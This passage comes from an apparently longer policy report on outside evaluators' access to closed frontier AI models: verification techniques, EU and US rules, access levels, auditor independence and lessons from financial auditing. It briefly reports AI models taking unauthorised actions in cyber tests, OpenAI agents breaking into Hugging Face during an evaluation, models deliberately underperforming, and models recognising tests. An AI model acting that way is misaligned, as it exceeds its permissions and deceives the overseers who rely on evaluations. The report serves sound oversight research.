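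A proof also leaves some of the evaluator's problems unsolved. The developer normally sees the test questions, because it produces the proof. A proof could cover an experiment that changes an activation, but each new experiment would need its own proof. The fingerprint shows only that the developer used the same weights throughout, so the developer would have to prove separately that customers get the same model.

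Secure multi-party computation can hide the weights from the evaluator and the questions from the developer at the same time. Each side splits its data into scrambled pieces, and the computers work on the pieces without reassembling them. *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* notes that this works in principle for any calculation, but the extra computation and network traffic can be prohibitive.

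A cheaper alternative is to check a sample. Under the scheme in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, the developer records what its computers did and gives the verifier fingerprints of the records. The verifier later picks some at random, and a secure system repeats those calculations. If 1% of the records are false, checking 300 of them finds at least one with this probability:

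- 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The scheme would switch to zero-knowledge proofs if they became practical. For now, it depends on a secure place to repeat the calculations, which again raises the question of whom to trust.

Some of these techniques may first become useful for confirming a model's identity. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that Anthropic has promised a prototype that would sign each output to tie it to a particular set of weights. An evaluator could then check that the model it tested is the one customers use, which none of the other methods guarantees.

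### Choosing a method

| Method | Who has to be trusted? | What can't the evaluator do? | Used on a closed frontier model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open inference with an egress limit | Whoever runs the servers | Download large datasets or hide experiments from the operator | No known case |
| Supervised work on site | Evaluators to keep secrets, and the developer to show its real systems | Keep tests secret or let others easily repeat the work | Yes, at Anthropic and OpenAI, but not to study activations |
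| Enclave | The chip manufacturers, whoever can open the server, and the authors of any code the evaluator can't inspect | Explore activations freely until somebody builds the interface | Only with prompts, on a small Gemini model |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Nobody's hardware, but the proof software has to be correct | Run large studies at a reasonable cost | No known case |

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those that exist. Without waiting for new hardware or better proofs, a developer could start to close this gap by inviting a few evaluators to its offices and letting them use an interface like NNsight on its own servers, with a low limit on how much they take home. The developer would see their experiments, but this does little harm in many studies of how a model works.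 Enclaves are worth the extra effort when the questions themselves must stay secret, as when a government tests whether a model can help to build a biological weapon.

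## Legal and voluntary rules on evaluators' access

Secure rooms and enclaves make it possible to inspect a closed model, but they don't oblige its developer to give anyone access. So far developers have mostly decided for themselves who gets it, and their decisions vary from one release to the next.

### What outside testers get

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (January 2026) reports that Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. Even with three weeks, evaluators usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun those that failed, so they tend to find only obvious faults. The paper also reports that no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box methods on a closed model.

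OpenAI describes somewhat wider access to GPT-5 in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Testers received early checkpoints, selected internal results and versions with fewer safeguards. Several groups could also read the model's raw reasoning, which helped them spot when it was deliberately underperforming. But by default, OpenAI gives testers only models that are ready for the public, and it decides when an evaluation needs more access.

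Government institutes have had some of the closest access. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers access to systems at several stages of development, unpublished configurations and internal security information. But this cooperation was voluntary, and a year later Anthropic declined to let the UK's AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, as Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. This was the first time AISI had missed the pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, according to Kelly (2026) in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. About two weeks later, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that AISI would not get to test new models from either company.

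Weeks before Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, AISI had reported unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 cyber test runs, most of them by the previous model, Mythos 5. Ticong found no stated reason for the decision. The timing may look like retaliation, but Anthropic had paused some outside cyber evaluations while it tightened containment, which could explain the decision. The break in access was also short, since AISI later tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2.

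Other outsiders did test the model behind Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic sells with more restrictions as Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic writes that METR's tests were consistent with its own view that Fable 5.1 poses a low risk in automated AI research. Anthropic could therefore cite independent testing while leaving out the institute that had just embarrassed it.

### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) explains one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that regulators will presume companies following the code comply with the Act. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting said they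 assumed the rules would cover only about 5 to 15 companies.

Two appendices deal with evaluators' access. Appendix 3.4 sets out what a developer must give the teams that evaluate its model:

- access to the model, including "as appropriate" its activations, gradients, logits and written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards
- information such as the system prompt, relevant training data and earlier test results
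- enough time, which for most risks and methods means at least 20 business days
- enough computing power, staff and engineering help

Appendix 3.5 also requires developers to bring in qualified outside evaluators and to give them adequate access, information, time and resources "pursuant to Appendix 3.4". The list in Appendix 3.4 therefore covers both employees and outsiders. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) interprets the appendices the same way.

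The effect of this list depends on the words "as appropriate". The code's glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum, which would favour evaluators who ask for activations. But the developer first judges what is appropriate, and may consider the risk to the model's security.

"Appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. Best practice is what developers themselves accept as the best way to handle a risk. If every developer refuses to show activations to outsiders, each can cite the others' refusals as evidence that it is following best practice.

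Developers have less control over the state of the art, because the code defines it as the forefront of research, governance and technology. Anthropic already uses a model's activations to detect and suppress test awareness, so an official could reasonably argue that the state of the art includes this method, at least for tests of deception.

A developer can skip outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the new model is no riskier than an earlier model that has already passed the process. To qualify, the new model's benchmark scores must be no higher than the earlier model's, apart from minor differences. The second is when the developer can't find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

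Once a model is on the market, outside evaluators must get free access to its most capable version, its reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards, but the list doesn't include activations. Evaluators do get better protection, because the developer must publish its selection criteria and may not retaliate against people who follow the testing rules. The developer also can't delay their publications by more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases.

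Developers must send the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, a report describing the access that internal and external evaluators received. The AI Office could use these reports to publish a short table listing, for each model, who had access to its activations, who could fine-tune it and for how long. This would cost little, reveal few trade secrets and show whether the code has changed evaluators' access.

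### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, regulates developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that covers how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report to what extent outside evaluators were involved.

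SB 53 doesn't require a developer to use outside evaluators or to give them activations, gradients or weights. A developer could apparently comply by reporting that it had used no outside evaluators. The law also set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster. Such a cluster could host open-weight models for researchers but wouldn't give them access to closed ones.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. Its final version largely follows California's approach, but sets a shorter deadline for reporting serious incidents and creates a state office to oversee developers. Like California's law, it doesn't give evaluators a right to inspect a model's internals. Both states rely on publicity, which may shame a company that allows no outside testing but won't help an evaluator who needs more time or a copy of the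 activations.

### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access* proposes three levels that would make "appropriate" more specific. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Closest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompting before release, with raw reasoning and versions without safety training | System prompt, topics in the training data, details of safeguards | GPT-5 |
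| AL2 | Fine-tuning, token probabilities and control over how the model picks words | Detailed descriptions of internal tests | No complete example, though companies have offered parts of it |
| AL3 | Reading and changing activations, gradients, fine-tuning with a custom training objective | Contents of the training data, full internal reports | None for a closed model |

Testers' access to GPT-5 only roughly matched AL1, because OpenAI gave different testers different kinds of access and doesn't say how long each had. Testers' access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell short of AL1, which requires at least 20 business days of access. With an open-weight model such as gpt-oss, anyone with enough GPUs has most of the model access in AL3, but not the information about the model's training data.

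The paper matches AL1 to best practice under the European code, AL2 to the state of the art and AL3 to more innovative methods. It suggests AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for significant jumps in capability and AL3 for the largest jumps or for releases that depend on the evaluation's result. It argues that companies could already offer AL2 without serious security risks.

AL2 would be a large improvement because it includes fine-tuning, but an evaluator with AL2 access still couldn't run the Louvre experiment. Labelling access to activations "more innovative" also makes it easier to refuse. That label was a fair description of practice in January 2026, but it is a poor guide to what evaluators need when a model may recognise that it is being tested.

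Four weeks of testing can significantly delay a release. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 around the start of September and Fable 5.2 in November, so 20 business days would be more than a third of the time between them. The model may also change while outsiders are testing it. Developers could reduce the delay by giving evaluators early checkpoints and then a few days to repeat the most important tests on the final version.

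### Four levels of assurance

An evaluator with excellent access to one model can still miss the main danger, so *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate scale for how much confidence an audit of a whole company deserves. The scale has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them.

Brundage and colleagues regard AAL-1, a time-limited audit that mostly covers a particular system, as the peak of current practice. They count METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4 among the first examples. METR's August 2026 review, based solely on Anthropic's internal version of a later report, would probably also rank no higher than AAL-1.

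At AAL-2, auditors see more unpublished information than at AAL-1, depend less on the company's statements and look at risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors would monitor the company continuously and could rule out significant deception by it.

The case for auditing a whole company is that narrower audits can make what the paper calls abstraction errors. An audit may correctly find that a flagship model is safe while a riskier version runs inside the company with wider permissions. Changing a filter or adding a tool can also make last month's results misleading. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, a risk that an audit of only the company's public products would not have covered.

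The scale is a useful warning to people studying internals against treating activations as the deepest form of access. Activations can help show why a model gave an answer, but not whether the company has another, undisclosed model. Finding that out takes staff interviews, computing records and knowledge of who approves a release.

The proposal's contributors include people from AVERI, METR and Apollo Research, which would have more work if companies adopted it. According to the paper, audits need meaningful safety standards to test companies against, and these are still immature. Without them, a company could pass a thorough audit just by keeping a weak promise.

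### The argument over equal access

In May 2026 Apollo Research and AVERI demanded that outside evaluators get access equivalent to what a developer's own evaluators use. A company could refuse only if it showed that the access was unnecessary or that an alternative worked equally well. This would shift the burden of proof to the company, because evaluators currently have to persuade it that they need the access.

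Apollo Research and AVERI also propose a minimum level of access for testing whether a model might escape human control. Outside evaluators would be able to see the model's raw reasoning and activations, fine-tune it, and use relevant tools and versions with fewer safeguards. They would also get any steering tools that the developer used to suppress the model's awareness of being tested. The two organizations suggest that the EU could write this minimum into guidance on the state of the art, or that governments could require it when they buy AI for high-stakes uses.

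The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, describes its members' practices in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). It supports outside assessment "where appropriate" and recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary" while protecting training data and weights. For open-ended testing, it says a representative version of the model and existing documents may be enough.

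The Forum has reasonable grounds for caution, since few outside groups can do this work securely, their methods vary in quality, and each engagement takes up the developer's staff time. The Forum also accepts that some assessments need more access than others. But the developer decides how much access is necessary, usually before the evaluator has found anything that would justify asking for more.

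Equal access for outside evaluators is the better starting point, because a company that used a method evidently thought it useful. But the rule should also set a fixed minimum. Otherwise, a company could comply by running shallow tests internally and giving outsiders the same shallow access. It might even avoid steering its models in tests so that it wouldn't have to share the steering tool.

Giving outside evaluators the same access as a developer's own staff doesn't make them equally capable, because the staff often know where in the model to look. Documentation and an engineer from the developer who can answer questions may therefore help evaluators as much as another kind of access would.

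### Who chooses, pays and approves publication

The European code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. It also lists signs of expertise for evaluation teams, such as a PhD, a widely used evaluation method or three years of relevant work. But the developer finds the evaluators and judges whether they qualify. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, but neither AEF-1 nor the code creates a body that licenses evaluators.

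It is difficult to pay evaluators without making them dependent on the developer. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors money or free use of its models, though some decline, and it promises that payment never depends on the results. This removes the most direct pressure, but an evaluator may still worry about not being invited back. The code doesn't specify how much of an evaluator's income can come from one developer before the evaluator counts as financially dependent.

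OpenAI also reviews and approves evaluators' publications, for confidentiality and factual accuracy. One contract excerpt it has released requires written approval before publication. The excerpt also treats as confidential anything the evaluator discovers through a model that OpenAI hasn't released by the planned publication date. So if OpenAI kept a model in-house because it was dangerous, the evaluator's findings would stay confidential unless the company agreed to release them.

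A second, more permissive excerpt ends most confidentiality obligations after two years and lets researchers publish results from a publicly available version. METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular have all published reports after OpenAI's review, so the company doesn't block all such reports. Readers can't tell how many findings it asked the evaluators to remove.

The European code limits publication delays to 30 business days, but only for testing after release. For evaluations before release, evaluators should control the publication of their findings, but only as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow. A contract with terms like those in OpenAI's first excerpt could therefore remove much of the control the code seems to give. Regulators could close this gap by extending the limit to evaluations before release, with exceptions for details that would help an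 attacker.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors disclose their financial ties, use standard contracts and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also call for payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine. Evaluators also need secure access, which these safeguards wouldn't provide. Taxpayers fund AISI, so it doesn't need Anthropic's money, but Anthropic could still deny it access to a release.

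### What financial auditing offers

Some US auditors have depended too much on their clients. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of that for work other than auditing. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board registers the firms that audit listed companies, sets their standards, inspects their work and can fine or ban them.

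Listed companies still pay their own auditors, but a committee of their independent directors chooses them. The law limits the other services an auditor may sell to its client and requires a new lead partner every five years. Fees on listed companies and brokers fund the PCAOB, so it doesn't have to negotiate its income with the firms it inspects.

The PCAOB's record shows why auditors need oversight. In 2023 its inspectors found that in 46% of the audits they reviewed, the firm hadn't gathered enough evidence for its opinion. The figure fell to 39% in 2024. Inspectors deliberately pick many risky audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. Oversight has also had failures. Former PCAOB employees helped the accounting firm KPMG learn in advance which of its audits the board would inspect, and KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

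The PCAOB's dispute with China is even closer to the problem of access. For years, Chinese authorities prevented the board from fully inspecting auditors in mainland China and Hong Kong. In 2020 Congress passed a law that would eventually remove companies from US stock exchanges if the board couldn't inspect their auditors. In December 2022 the board announced that it had obtained full access for the first time. The threat of losing a valuable market seems to have secured this access within two years, after years of negotiation had failed.

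Governments could set the same kind of condition for AI by refusing to buy a frontier model for sensitive work, or to allow its release, unless a qualified evaluator had received a specified level of access. This would be more useful at first than copying the PCAOB's whole inspection system, because only a few organisations now evaluate frontier models in depth. A small public body could keep a list of approved evaluators, assign one to each major release and pay the evaluator from a levy on developers.

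Financial auditing is only partly comparable to AI evaluation, because auditors check accounts against detailed rules that accountants developed over decades, while AI evaluators still disagree about what their tests measure. A licensing body that set strict methods now could make evaluators keep using tests that newer models can recognise. It would do better to begin with rules on conflicts of interest, security and publication, which don't depend on the science of evaluation.

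### Two proposals from November 2026

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, the signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common risk limits, and the US, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The call adds little for evaluators, because the companies can still decide when testing is appropriate and the European code already asks for more.

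Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside frontier laboratories and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

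Suspicion is reasonable when a leading company helps write its own regulations, but mandatory access would also remove a power that Anthropic used in September, when it withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI. A 60-day wait would leave enough time for the 20 business days in the European code. Evaluators working inside a laboratory could also learn its systems before a release, so they would have a better idea of where to look. To be independent, they would need an employer other than the laboratory and the right to report problems without its approval. The law would also have to name activations and fine-tuning, or a developer could give these evaluators only chat access and claim that it was appropriate.
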